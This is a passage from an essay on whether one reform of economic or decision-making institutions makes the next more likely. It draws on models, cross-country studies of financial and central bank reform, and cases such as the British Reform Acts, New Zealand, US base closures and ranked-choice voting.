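People also tend to confuse the speed of reform with its extent. Hungary is among Hellman's advanced reformers, but its first elected government followed an explicitly gradual strategy and built on communist-era reforms. His results therefore count against stopping halfway more than against going slowly.

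No country can carry out every reform at once. A government can free prices overnight, but it takes years to break up monopolies or to set up courts that enforce contracts. Even the fastest reformer goes through a period when some people can profit because some reforms are in place and others are not.

A first reform may also be too small to show voters who would gain from going further. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers have to pay for retraining before they find out whether they are suited to the export industry. A slight tariff cut raises export wages too little to make retraining worthwhile, so nobody retrains and nobody discovers that they would benefit. However, a larger first cut may frighten voters who dislike risk.

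The chance of reversal also matters. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* used earlier estimates from transition countries to simulate growth under the two strategies, and found that even a fairly small probability of reversal was enough to favour gradual reform. Politicians who look no further than the next election also tend to favour gradual reform.

### Ignorance and vested interests

Whether to reform in stages depends largely on why people would refuse the full reform. A trial can persuade people who don't know whether the reform will work. But if someone powerful would benefit most from a partial reform, the trial may become permanent.

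Suppose a small group of traders can block any reform. They get 10 a year under the old system, 50 under a partial reform and 20 under a complete one. Everyone else gets 10, 8 and 14 respectively. If the complete reform is put to a single vote, everyone accepts it because they all get more than 10. If it is split into two steps, the traders accept the first but block the second because their income would fall from 50 to 20. If the others foresee this, they will reject the first step, since it would leave them with 8 permanently.

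The traders stop the process because they gain from the first step, can veto the second, and would lose part of their gains if the second went ahead. Changing any of these conditions would make a second reform possible again. If the complete reform paid the traders 60, they would campaign for it. If they had no veto, everyone else would outvote them. If the first step had mainly benefited other people, the traders wouldn't have had 50 a year to defend.

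A reformer can also change what happens if the second vote fails. Suppose the partial reform expires after three years unless the legislature completes it. The traders then have to choose between 20 and 10, so they vote to complete it. An expiry date legally forces Roland's choice between going forward and going back, and it also makes reversal easier for people who doubt the reform. The expiry date fails if the traders can get the partial reform extended, so an extension should need the consent of people who are losing from the partial reform.

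In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) model whether a reform passes as depending on how many bodies must approve it, how much society would gain and how much it would cost to compensate the losers. They collected 3,590 successful and failed reforms of business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Among countries that began with similar regulations, richer ones reformed more than poorer ones.

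The problem is harder when the complete reform would leave the blocking group worse off than it was at the start. A single vote on the whole package then fails, and an expiry date doesn't help. *Economics and Politics of Alternative Institutional Reforms* (Caselli and Gennaioli, 2008) shows how a first reform might still divide the opposition.

In one model, established owners are protected from competition, and some of them run their firms badly. Deregulation would let new firms in and hurt every owner. Financial reform, such as better enforcement of loan contracts, would let capable outsiders borrow enough to buy the badly run firms. Their owners could then sell at a good price, so they may support financial reform now even if deregulation will follow.

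Suppose 30 people out of 100 own firms, 12 of them good managers and 18 bad ones, and any 25 people can block a new law. All 30 owners oppose immediate deregulation, so they block it. But if a single law brings in financial reform now and deregulation in five years, the 18 bad managers may prefer to sell their firms, which leaves only 12 opponents, and the law passes. Five years later there are again 30 owners, all good managers who stand to lose from deregulation and would like to cancel it. But cancelling it would take a new law, which the other 70 people can block.

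The second reform survives because it is already enacted when the new owners arrive. If the reformer had waited five years to propose it, the 30 owners would have blocked it, as their predecessors would have. So a first reform can weaken one group of opponents and create another, and when the reformer commits to the second reform determines which group's opposition matters.

Caselli and Gennaioli find a similar order in nine rich countries, where financial reform began in the mid-1970s and deregulation of product markets only in the 1980s. They concede that there may be other explanations and that they found few case studies of what owners wanted. Italy offers some support, because its treasury owned loss-making companies and pushed for stronger shareholder protection so that it could sell them.

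Eastern Europe fits the theory less well. Managers who were given state firms should have wanted good financial law so that they could sell them, but Hellman describes managers who became owners and then prevented effective supervision of companies. Either can happen, depending on what an owner can get without selling the firm. If a buyer could pay 60 for a firm but its owner can take 80 out of it by selling off the machinery, the owner will oppose any law that protects the firm. Caselli and Gennaioli themselves note that few effective reforms followed privatization in Russia, while Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic went much further.

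The council could face the same problem on a small scale. Suppose department heads learn to write proposals that score well with the forecasting panel and win larger budgets as a result. A public register of final costs would show which of them had understated theirs, so the heads who gained from the panel would have reason to oppose the register. If the council can create it by an ordinary vote, their objections may not matter much. But if each department has to agree to release its own records, the panel may have made the register harder to create, even though the two reforms would work well together.

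### Courts before elections

A similar dispute concerns the order in which a dictatorship should introduce democratic reforms. In *Electing to Fight* (2005), the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries run a higher risk of war if they begin holding competitive elections while their courts, civil service and press are weak. Politicians may then win votes by stirring up hostility towards neighbouring countries or minorities, as Slobodan Milošević did in Serbia, because no institution restrains them. Mansfield and Snyder therefore thought it safer to build the institutions first.

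Thomas Carothers, who studies efforts to promote democracy abroad, replied in *The "Sequencing Fallacy"* (2007) that this advice relies on dictators to act against their own interests. An independent court limits the ruler, so most autocrats who promise the rule of law first and elections later deliver neither. He accepted that a country may need a functioning state before it can hold meaningful elections, but otherwise he preferred to start opening up political competition at once and widen it gradually. Mansfield and Snyder answered that they weren't advising anyone to trust dictators, and that a premature attempt at democracy could make later attempts harder and more violent.

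Carothers's objection has the same structure as the traders' veto. A ruler may welcome courts that settle commercial disputes, because they attract investment and bring in taxes. But the ruler could lose power in an election and also controls whether one is held, so the process stops after the country has efficient commercial courts and before it holds elections.

But holding elections first can create the same trap, because the winner may be able to block the creation of courts that could overrule the government. Still, an elected leader who may lose the next election has some reason to want judges who would protect a defeated party, and much more reason than a ruler who expects to stay for life. Hellman found that economic reform went further where governments changed often, which gives this argument some indirect support, though his ratings mostly concern markets.

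Mansfield and Snyder's strongest point is that the effects of some reforms are very hard to reverse. A country can cancel a tariff cut but not a civil war that began with an election campaign. In the example of the trial stage, this means a very large c, and a large enough c makes even a promising first step not worth the risk. Their advice is therefore most persuasive for countries where armed groups or ethnic parties are ready to fight over the result. Carothers's is more persuasive where the main danger is a ruler who will always find a reason to wait.

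## What cross-country data show about reform following reform

Some of the mechanisms described so far make a second reform more likely, and others make it less likely. Economists can rarely tell from a single country's history which of these mechanisms was at work, so they have compared dozens of countries over several decades. Most of this research concerns how far governments freed their financial systems. Countries that had reformed often reformed again, but it is hard to tell whether the earlier reform was part of the reason.

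### Why reforms cluster

In a hypothetical group of 100 cities, half have energetic mayors and a 40 per cent chance of reforming something in any year, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. One reform doesn't change the chance of another. In the first year, 25 cities reform on average, 20 of them with energetic mayors. In the second year, an average of 34 per cent of those 25 reform again, compared with 22 per cent of the other 75. The mayors explain the whole difference, even though it looks as if one reform led to another.

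A cascade needs state dependence, meaning that past reform itself changes the chance of later reform. Lasting differences between places can produce the same pattern, as in the example of the mayors. So can a shock that hits many countries at once, such as a fall in world interest rates that makes reform easier everywhere for several years. A country may also be copying its neighbour, taking its second step only after seeing the neighbour take one. Or a government may announce a single programme and carry it out over five years, which looks like five reforms in a row in annual data.

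Researchers can account for common shocks by comparing countries within the same year, and they can account for copying by including a measure of what neighbouring countries have done. For lasting differences, they usually compare each country with itself at other times, a method called "fixed effects". This would solve the problem in the mayors example, but it creates another.

Suppose each city instead tosses a coin every year and reforms if it comes up heads, so that one reform has no effect on the chance of another. A researcher with two years of data compares each city with itself. She can't use the cities that did nothing in the first year, because they began both years in the same position. The remaining cities all reformed in the first year, and about half of them reform in the second, so she wrongly concludes that one reform halves the chance of another. The economist Stephen Nickell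 analysed this kind of bias in 1981. It shrinks slowly as the number of years grows.

Comparing different countries therefore tends to exaggerate a cascade, while comparing each country with itself over time tends to hide one. When the two methods give different estimates, the true effect is probably between them.

### Financial liberalization

Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies for every year from 1973 to 1996. They gave each economy 0 to 3 points on each of six aspects of financial policy, including control of interest rates, control of credit and state ownership of banks. The total could range from 0, for full government control, to 18. In 1996 India scored 6 and the United Kingdom 18.

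The score stayed the same in over 76 per cent of country-years. It rose by one or two points in another 15 per cent, rose by three or more in about 5 per cent, and fell in the rest.

Abiad and Mody found that highly controlled systems mostly stayed as they were, even though they had the most left to free. Countries that had loosened controls even slightly were much more likely to go further. Reform was most common in the middle of the scale and became rarer near the top, where little remained to be done. Abiad and Mody concluded that even small reforms "carry the seeds of future reforms".

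They suggest several reasons why one reform may lead to another. A first reform may show people who feared it that they benefit from it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters who reject a reform never find this out. Officials may also gain the skills to carry out the next reform. The people who gain from a reform may grow stronger and lobby for more, although the early winners Hellman studied opposed further reform.

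A reform can also create a problem that only another reform will solve. In the 1970s Japan's government needed to finance large deficits, so it developed a market for government bonds. That created demand for a more open market in corporate bonds. As the corporate market grew, it took business from commercial banks, which were barred from it. The government eventually had to allow banks a wider range of activities.

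Japan is good evidence that a cascade can happen, because each step had a visible cause, but the statistics are weaker evidence that cascades are common. Abiad and Mody call the pattern "learning", but their index measures policies, not what anyone had learned. A country may also have been in the middle of the scale because it was partway through a planned programme. Most of the East Asian economies they studied liberalized in small steps over about a decade, and some of those steps may have been planned from the start.

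Their result also depends on the method. Huang (2006), in *On the political economy of financial reform*, started from their study but compared each country with itself over time and allowed for shocks that countries share. He found that countries reformed less when they were already more liberalized, and that a country's distance from its regional leader didn't appear to matter. Only some of Abiad and Mody's findings about shocks and crises held up in his tests.

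Huang's result doesn't settle the matter either, for the reason the coin example shows. With only 24 years of data, his method would tend to find that reform discourages further reform even if it had no effect. In *The political economy of financial reform*, Zandberg, de Haan and Elhorst (2012) tested Huang's later published version on 62 countries from 1975 to 2005 and found that several of his main results were not robust. The main changes they report concern democracy and national income, so these changes do little to restore support for the original cascade finding.

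### Learning from other countries

More recently, researchers have studied why so many countries freed their financial systems at about the same time. In *Global Contagion of Financial Reforms*, Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) extended the data to 90 countries from 1973 to 2014, with reform measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the reforms came between the late 1980s and the late 1990s. At the peak, 63 of the 90 countries had reformed within three years.

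Li and colleagues built a model of how a government chooses its level of liberalization. In simplified form,

chosen level = κ × level among political allies + belief about growth/ψ + other influences

Governments count as allies to the extent that they vote alike at the United Nations, and κ measures how strongly a government wants to keep in step with its allies. The belief is the government's estimate of how much liberalization helps growth. It revises this estimate every year based on how its own economy and others have done, giving more weight to evidence from nearby countries. ψ is the political penalty for departing from what allies and domestic conditions make acceptable. The other influences include democracy, economic crises and world interest rates.

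In the July 2025 revision of *Policy Contagion* (first published in 2021), Li and colleagues estimate that learning accounts for 49 per cent of the average pace of reform, political alignment for 42 per cent and everything else for 7 per cent. Their estimates in the 2024 version were 43, 41 and 13 per cent.

They estimate κ at about 0.42, which gives a rough idea of how far reform spreads through alignment. If some outside event raised every country's level by 0.1, the wish to keep in step would add 0.042, then 0.018 and so on, for a total of

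0.1/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.17

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier model of a run of reforms, with r equal to 0.42, but here one country's reform prompts the same reform in another country. This pattern is closer to Hanson's forecast of futarchy spreading between organizations than to a council that keeps improving itself.

A government learning from its own experience is the closest thing here to a cascade within one country. Li and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of all learning to this, or roughly a fifth of the total pace of reform. Their estimate for the peak years of the reform wave is unstable, rising from about 10 per cent of learning in the 2024 version of the paper to about 30 per cent in the revision. Even this kind of learning is only about whether to have more of the same policy.

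These shares also depend on the model's assumptions. Li and colleagues could not observe governments' beliefs, so they inferred them from growth rates and the choices governments made. Countries that vote together at the United Nations may also trade with each other, borrow from the same lenders and hire the same advisers. Li and colleagues checked whether loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) explained the results, but including the loans changed little.

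Their model predicted liberalization after 2002 more accurately than versions without learning and alignment. A harder test would be to compare it with a forecast of no change from the previous year. In Abiad and Mody's data, that forecast would have been exactly right more than three quarters of the time.

### Central banks

Unlike interest-rate controls, which are policies, central bank independence is part of a decision process. It depends on who sets monetary policy, who appoints them, what goals they must follow and whether the government can order them to lend it money. Research on central banks therefore offers the closest cross-country statistical comparison to the council's forecasting panel.

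Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, read the central bank laws of about 155 countries from 1972 to 2017 and used 42 questions about each law to build an index of central bank independence from 0 to 1. He counted 2,490 changes to these laws, but only 286 altered the bank's independence. That is fewer than two per country in 45 years, which leaves few chances to see one reform follow another. These reforms also tended to be packages, with each changing the score on an average of nearly three of the index's six sections, such as the bank's board, its goals or its lending to the government.

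In the abstracts of his 2018 and 2022 drafts, Romelli names initial reforms that increased central bank independence as an important driver of change, which sounds like a cascade. In a summary of the published article, he writes instead that countries with less independent central banks, and those further below their regional average, are more likely to increase independence. His tables mostly support this second account, in which countries are catching up.

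The case for a cascade comes from Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in central bank design* (2018), which mainly compares countries with each other. As in Abiad and Mody's study, reform appeared most likely at middling levels of central bank independence. But these estimates include a country's own level twice, directly and as part of the gap between the country and its region. A country that makes its central bank more independent also closes that gap, which reduces the pressure to reform.

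Combining the two effects while holding the neighbours' average constant moves the peak down to an index of about 0.3. In Romelli's fullest set of estimates of this kind, going from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the odds of a larger increase in independence by about 1.6, and going from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the odds to about a seventh of their level at 0.3. So even the method that tends to exaggerate a cascade shows one only among the least independent banks.

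When the same paper compares each country with itself, the rising part of the curve disappears, and more independence goes with a smaller next increase at every level. The result is similar in the 2022 draft, which uses more controls. When a country's index is 0.10 higher, its next annual change tends to be about 0.01 lower, again holding its neighbours constant. At that rate, about half of a lead gained through reform would disappear in seven years, mostly because other countries catch up.

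Nickell's bias makes that speed unreliable. With 133 countries followed for an average of 29 years, the same method would have produced roughly the same figure even if the index had moved at random, with no tendency to catch up. Catching up is still the better description, because Romelli also compares countries with each other in the 2022 draft and finds that those with less independent central banks make more increases, especially large ones. Part of this is inevitable, since a central bank that already scores 0.9 has little room to increase its score.

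Outside pressure had larger and clearer effects. Countries preparing to join a monetary union, mostly the euro area, raised their index by about 0.04 a year more than others for five years, or about 0.2 in all, because it was a condition of joining. A country that reformed its central bank several times on the way to the euro was probably following a timetable rather than responding to its earlier reforms.

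Romelli also checked whether each country had written its central bank's independence into its constitution. Countries that had done so were less likely to increase that independence further, after accounting for how independent the bank already was. This fits the concern that entrenching a first reform can make the next one harder, although countries that choose constitutional protection may differ in other ways.

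### Reversals after financial crises

Until the mid-1990s, financial liberalization seemed very durable. Abiad and Mody found only two large reversals, in Argentina in 1982 and Venezuela in 1994, and none among countries that had fully liberalized.

The popular idea that a crisis opens the way to reform held for only some kinds of crisis. When a country had trouble paying for its imports and foreign debts, the chance of a large reform in a given year rose from 3.1 to 9.7 per cent. In a banking crisis, that chance fell from 5.5 to 2.6 per cent, and the chance of a reversal rose from 2.3 to 9.5 per cent. In these crises, governments often nationalized failing banks or offered strong banks a temporary monopoly in return for taking over weak ones.

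The 2008 financial crisis was a larger test. In 2009 Nigeria's central bank began guaranteeing loans to small firms at below-market interest rates. In 2013 it raised the share of public deposits that banks had to hold in reserve from 12 to 50 per cent. Nigeria's score for freedom from credit controls fell from 3, the maximum, to 1 and then to 0.

Li and colleagues used their model to estimate how many such reversals the crisis caused. They replaced the growth shocks of 2008 and 2009 with ordinary ones and ran the simulation 1,000 times. In the 2024 version of the paper, removing the crisis reduced the number of reversals by 48.1 per cent. The 2025 revision lowers that estimate to 39.2 per cent, so about three fifths of the reversals would have happened anyway.

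Most of the reversals took place in developing countries, although the crisis began in the United States. Li and colleagues think the governments of these developing countries saw rich countries with free financial systems doing badly and became less convinced that liberalization helped growth. When the researchers removed this learning from the model, many of the reversals disappeared. Removing the influence of political alignment with rich countries made no difference in the revised version.

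The learning that had spread reform in the 1990s thus helped to undo it later. The cascade argument relies on people acting on evidence, but people who do so will also repeal reforms when the evidence turns against them. Repeal can be a success for the decision process even though it ends the run of reforms, or a mistake if people infer too much from one dramatic event.

Central banks lost some independence after financial crises as well. Romelli's 2018 estimates imply, though imprecisely, that a banking crisis in the previous two years roughly doubled the rate at which countries reduced independence. Some of these reductions result from how his index defines independence. It counts responsibility for supervising banks as a loss of independence, because that responsibility may conflict with controlling inflation. A government that gave its central bank this job after 2008 therefore lowered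 the bank's score while adding to its powers.

### From one kind of reform to another

So far, "further reform" has meant more reform in the same area. A stronger test of a cascade is whether reform in one area leads to reform in another. Li and colleagues say that their model could in principle include several kinds of reform at once, but that estimating that version would take more computing power than they have.

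Two studies of rich countries examine whether reform in one area leads to reform in another. Høj, Galasso and colleagues (2006), in *The Political Economy of Structural Reform*, found that countries that had opened their product markets to more competition were more likely to loosen their labour laws later. Fiori, Nicoletti and colleagues (2012), in *Employment Effects of Product and Labour Market Reforms*, also found signs that product market reform promotes labour market reform.

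The usual explanation comes from the economists Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi. A firm protected from competition earns extra profits, and strong labour laws help its workers claim a share of them. In a hypothetical case where protection brings in an extra $10,000 a year per worker and the workers get half, each has $5,000 a year to defend. If competition cuts the extra profit to $2,000, each has only $1,000 to defend and may fight less hard against changes to labour law.

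Fiori and colleagues also found that opening product markets raised employment more where labour laws were strict. Product-market and labour-market reforms were therefore partly substitutes, unlike the council's panel and register. Each did less good once the other was in place, but one still seemed to make the other more likely. A cascade can therefore continue because opposition has weakened, even when the later reforms bring smaller benefits.

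These findings have the same problems as the financial studies. A government that believes in markets may reform product markets first and labour markets later because labour reform is harder to pass. The European Union also pressed many of these countries to open their product markets. It is plausible that the first reform weakened opposition to the second, but the statistics can't rule out that governments planned both from the start.

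Democratization is more relevant to the council because it changes how a country makes decisions. Romelli's 2022 draft finds that the central bank index rose by about 0.03 more than usual in the year a country became a democracy, a modest change that is about a seventh of the rise that came with preparing for a monetary union. Both changes happened in the same year, so the new democratic process may have produced the central bank reform, or the people who brought in democracy may already have wanted an independent bank.

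The evidence on whether democracy brings financial reform is inconsistent. Huang found that more democratic countries reformed less, but this was one of the results that changed when Zandberg and colleagues used newer data. Li and colleagues found a small positive effect, and the worldwide wave of reform looked almost the same when they removed the spread of democracy from their model. Campos and Coricelli (2013) report that the relationship changes direction, so that in countries well short of full democracy, a move towards it may slow or even reverse economic reform.

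If that is right, a partial improvement in a decision process could make other reforms less likely for a time. A new parliament might be strong enough to block a finance minister but too weak to pass a programme of its own. Together, these studies give no reason to expect a more democratic process to reliably produce economic reform. But they don't test whether it produces better decisions, because a government can decide well and still choose not to liberalize.

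### Applying the findings to decision processes

There is reasonable evidence that countries influence each other's reforms and that crises can reverse them. The evidence that one reform makes the next more likely within the same country is much weaker. It is strongest for countries taking their first steps away from tight financial control, but even there, whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the statistical method. For central banks, catching up explains more of the reform than a cascade does.

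Financial reform also has sources of support that a forecasting panel lacks, so a cascade should be harder to start with decision processes than with banks. Firms that profit from a freed market can pay lobbyists to extend the reform, and their competitors demand the same freedom. Countries also have a reason to keep up with their neighbours' reforms, because they compete for international investors. A forecasting panel would employ only a few analysts, and investors are unlikely to leave a city because its council makes poor forecasts.

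The slowdown at the top of Abiad and Mody's scale, however, is a poor guide to whether a council with good forecasts would run out of reforms. Financial reform must eventually slow down because a fully liberalized system has nothing left to free, whereas decision processes have no obvious upper limit. The council could still improve its budgeting, its hearings and the way it appoints the panel.

The cascade argument depends most on an organization using its improved process to judge its own rules, and none of these studies measures that step. An independent central bank sets interest rates but doesn't normally advise the legislature on how to run elections or draft budgets, so even a perfect bank might leave the rest of the government's procedures unchanged. The indices also measure laws rather than practice, so two countries may have the same score even if the finance minister in only one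 of them still phones the central bank governor before each decision.

Close votes would allow a better test. Suppose researchers found 200 city councils that had approved a forecasting panel by one vote and 200 that had rejected one by the same margin. The two groups should have been about equally ready for reform, since a single absent member could have changed the result. If the councils with a panel changed their budgeting or appointment rules more often over the next ten years, the panel would probably be the reason. The researchers would need to exclude reforms that were part of the original proposal and check whether the other councils adopted a panel later. They should also count how many of the new rules survived, because a council could reform often by replacing one failed procedure with another.

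## What happened after past reforms of decision-making

Until someone runs a test like that, the best evidence on decision processes comes from following individual reforms long enough to see what came next. Five have left a useful record: the widening of the British vote, New Zealand's economic and electoral reforms, the American commission on military bases, ranked-choice voting in the United States, and betting markets that make or advise on decisions. Something followed the first reform in every case, but it is much harder to tell whether it would have happened anyway.

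### The British vote from 1832 to 1928

In just under a century, Parliament passed five main Acts that turned an electorate of fairly prosperous men into one of nearly all adults.

| Act | Who gained the vote | Years since the previous Act | Voters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men, mainly in towns | – | 0.8 million |
| 1867 | Most male householders in towns | 35 | 2.5 million |
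| 1884 | Most male householders in the countryside | 17 | 5.7 million |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men, and most women over 30 | 34 | 21.4 million |
| 1928 | All other women from the age of 21 | 10 | 28.9 million |

The four gaps between the five Acts are too few to show whether each Act made the next one easier. Parliament never reversed any of the extensions, which looks like a cascade, but a cascade should also have shortened the gaps, and the third is twice as long as the second. What happened during the gaps is more useful evidence.

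The ministers behind the 1832 Act presented it as a final settlement. An elite that fears further reform has good reason to want such a promise, and this one held for 35 years, longer than most of the men who voted for it stayed in Parliament. In 1839 the Chartists, a mass working-class movement, petitioned for votes for all men with over a million signatures. The House of Commons, now elected under the new rules, refused to consider the petition by 235 votes to 46, and refused a larger one in 1842 by 287 to 49. Like Hellman's early winners, many of those who had gained from the first reform preferred to stop there. Lord John Russell, who had introduced the 1832 Act and later called it final, changed his mind and proposed further extensions of the vote in 1852, 1854 and 1860, but all three proposals failed.

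Fear of unrest may explain the extensions that did pass. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites gave people votes to prevent revolution, because people would not have believed a promise of better treatment without votes. There is good evidence for this in 1832. Aidt and Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places near the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. But Chartism, a larger movement than the riots, did not win anyone the vote, and young women gained the vote in 1928 without any fear that they would start a revolution.

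Party competition explains the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 better. The defeat of a modest Liberal bill in 1866 brought down the government. The Conservatives then passed a much wider one in 1867, partly to take credit for settling the question. The Liberals expected the farm workers who gained the vote in the 1884 Act to support them. The Conservative majority in the House of Lords let that Act through only after the parties had agreed on new constituency boundaries, which gave the Conservatives some protection.

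These explanations allow for some cascade effect, because the 1832 Act had changed party competition. It required an annual register of voters, so the parties set up local organizations to get their supporters onto it. By 1867 they were much better equipped to compete for new voters. The 1867 Act also gave labourers the vote in towns but not in villages, a difference that was hard to defend.

The clearest link is between the last two Acts. Women could not vote in parliamentary elections before 1918. Afterwards they made up about two fifths of the electorate, and any party that opposed equal treatment risked losing their votes. The 1918 Act, however, owed much to the First World War. The old rules required voters to have lived at one address for a year, which would have excluded many soldiers, so Parliament had to rewrite them anyway.

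Some reforms of other decision processes followed too. In 1835 the reformed Parliament replaced closed town corporations, many of which had chosen their own members, with elected councils. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and strict limits on campaign spending in 1883. The 1835 reform comes closest to fitting the cascade argument, since the new House of Commons contained fewer members who owed their seats to those corporations. But the same party had promoted both the reform of Parliament and the 1835 reform, so they may have been parts of one programme.

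### New Zealand after 1984

New Zealand's Labour Party took office in July 1984 during a currency crisis. Over the next six years it floated the dollar, cut subsidies and sold state firms. It also changed how the government made decisions. A 1989 law gave the central bank one main goal, stable prices, and required its governor and the finance minister to agree on a public inflation target. Another law that year made the government keep its accounts much as a company would.

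In 1994 a government led by the rival National Party added the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which obliges ministers to publish their aims for spending and debt and the Treasury to publish forecasts before each election. This reform depended in practice on the earlier one, because the new accounts made the forecasts more informative. The Act also had a separate cause. When National won the 1990 election, its ministers found the public finances much worse than they had expected and had to rescue the Bank of New Zealand.

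New Zealand's later change of electoral system is more surprising. Under the old rules, a party could win a majority of seats with well under half the vote, as Labour did in 1984 with 43 per cent. There was no second chamber or entrenched constitution to slow a majority government down. Labour used this power to carry out a programme it had not put to the voters, and National continued it after campaigning against parts of it. In a 1992 referendum, 85 per cent of those voting wanted a different electoral system. The next year, voters chose a proportional one by 54 per cent to 46.

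This account, in which voters changed the process because they disliked what governments had done with it, leaves out earlier problems with the electoral system itself. In 1978 and 1981, National won more seats than Labour with fewer votes, and smaller parties won many votes but almost no seats. Labour set up a royal commission on the electoral system in 1985, and the commission recommended proportional representation in 1986, before many of the most unpopular economic measures.

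The anger was probably still decisive. Neither main party wanted to give up a system that let it govern alone, and Labour never held the referendum it had promised. The final result was also close, and would have been reversed if four voters in a hundred had switched sides. If the economic reforms moved that many, they caused the electoral reform, though in a way that few of the economic reformers wanted. The chairman of Telecom, a former state company that the government had sold in 1990, led the campaign against the change.

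Proportional representation made it harder to impose another programme like the first, because governments usually needed the support of more than one party. It didn't undo the first programme. The central bank kept its independence, although Parliament added employment to its goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

Voters kept the new electoral system in 2011 by 58 per cent to 42. The vote triggered a review, in which the Electoral Commission recommended lowering the threshold that entitles a party to seats from 5 per cent of the vote to 4. The government left the threshold unchanged. The parties in Parliament already knew how a lower threshold would affect them, so the new system was no easier to change even though it had become secure.

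### Closing American military bases

Sometimes people can't vote out a bad rule until they change the voting procedure. In *Meta-Rules*, Romer uses the commission on military bases, whose lists Congress had to accept or reject as a whole, to correct the belief that a democracy will steadily replace bad rules with better ones.

An invented example shows why members of Congress might accept such a change. Suppose 100 members each have one base in their district and the country needs to close ten. The closures would save 0.5 for every district, but a district that lost its base would also lose 3. If members can amend the list, the ten unlucky ones will trade favours to get their own bases removed. Before there is a list, each member has a one in ten chance of being unlucky, and so expects

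0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2

from a commission whose list nobody can amend. All 100 have reason to vote for it. Once the list appears, 90 of them gain and vote to let it stand. In Fernandez and Rodrik's tariff example, voters rejected a good reform because they didn't know who would gain. Here members accept one because they don't know who will lose.

The record fits this account well. After a 1977 law made closures much harder, the Department of Defense closed no major base for over a decade. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 then closed nearly 100, and the 2005 round closed about two dozen more. The House of Representatives voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the 2005 list. The end of the Cold War explains some of the closures, because the armed forces were shrinking and members could see that some bases had to close, but it doesn't explain why Congress accepted the lists in full.

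Congress has authorized no further round since 2005. The Department of Defense asked for one every year from 2012 to 2017 and estimated that about a fifth of its base capacity was surplus. Members had several reasons to refuse. Congress's auditors reported that the cost of the 2005 round had risen from $21 billion to $35 billion, and that its expected net savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to $10 billion. If the saving for each district in the example falls by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.14, every member expects to lose 0.16 from another round. Members also had less faith that everyone would respect the list, because in 1995 President Clinton had kept jobs at two listed bases in California and Texas, both important states in the next election, by moving the work to private contractors.

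The reform ended without a repeal because each authorization covered only particular rounds. The time limit may have helped win over doubtful members in 1988 and 1990. It also meant that the people the commission constrained had to keep renewing it, so the reform stopped when they lost interest.

Congress tried similar designs elsewhere. In 2010 it created a board whose proposals for limiting the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, would take effect unless Congress acted. No president appointed anyone to it, and Congress abolished it in 2018. That same year, Congress approved a commission to review veterans' hospitals and clinics, but the commission ended in 2022 when a group of senators refused to confirm its members. A board that recommends sales of surplus federal buildings did start work, but its results have been modest.

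These attempts show that a reform's success in one area can lead people to propose it in others, but not that it makes the reform easier to carry out there. The base commission may not have been their only model, because Congress had been voting on trade agreements without amendments since the 1970s. Members may also have learned from the base closures how effective such a commission could be. A senator with a half-empty veterans' hospital at home had more reason to stop the commission before it met than to wait for its list of closures.

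### Ranked-choice voting in the United States

In a ranked-choice election, voters rank the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat until someone has a majority. Supporters hope this rewards candidates who appeal beyond their own party.

American cities have adopted ranked ballots in two waves. In the first, between 1915 and the 1940s, about two dozen elected their councils by a proportional form of ranked voting. Anyone who studied the reform in 1940 would have seen steady growth, but by the early 1960s every city except Cambridge, Massachusetts, had dropped it. New York City did so in 1947, after Communists had won seats.

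The second wave began when San Francisco adopted ranked-choice voting in 2002. Neighbouring cities followed, as did Minneapolis and later New York City. But Burlington, Vermont, dropped the system in 2010 after a disputed mayoral election and has since brought it back. Utah let its cities try it, and the number using it rose from two in 2019 to 23 in 2021, then fell to 12 in 2023.

Maine's voters adopted ranked-choice voting statewide in 2016. The legislature passed a law in 2017 that would have delayed and probably ended it, but voters blocked the law in 2018. Maine later extended the system to presidential elections, which was easy because the state already had the ballots and the counting procedure. Alaska's voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2020, together with an open primary from which the top four candidates advance regardless of party.

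Opposition spread as well. Tennessee and Florida banned ranked-choice voting in 2022, and by the end of 2025 at least 17 states had done so. In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected statewide adoption, and Missouri's voters approved a ban. A city can also lose a reform because of events elsewhere. Memphis, Tennessee, voted for ranked-choice voting in 2008 and again in 2018 but had never used it when the state banned it.

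States passed the bans after ranked-choice voting had spread to places that national politicians noticed, which suggests backlash. But many of the states with bans had no city close to adopting it. Republicans controlled most of their legislatures, and opposing it had become a party position by then. The bans may therefore have spread much as the reform had, with national groups promoting the same measure from state to state.

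Alaska provides the best evidence on whether ranked-choice voting becomes more secure with use. Voters approved it in 2020 with 50.6 per cent. Repeal efforts failed in 2024 and again in November 2026, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*. The first failed by fewer than 1,000 votes. The second failed by 18,655 votes, with 53.5 per cent voting against repeal, according to the unofficial count that Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*. Mock (2026), in *Alaskans vote in support of ranked-choice voting for third time*, counts all three votes as endorsements.

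Growing familiarity could explain the wider margin, but so could the political climate. Stone (2026) reports in *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* that support for repeal came mainly from Republicans. Alaska's Democrats had a good year in 2026, winning the governorship. Percival notes that the measure would also have ended rules requiring disclosure of where political donations come from, so some people may have voted against it for that reason. The system survived the repeal vote even though voters had just been through an unusually confusing campaign, with two candidates named Dan Sullivan on the Senate ballot, so it is probably fairly secure for now.

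Even so, its survival in Alaska has not led to an obvious second reform, and its supporters have had to spend money and effort for six years defending the first.

### Betting markets that advise or decide

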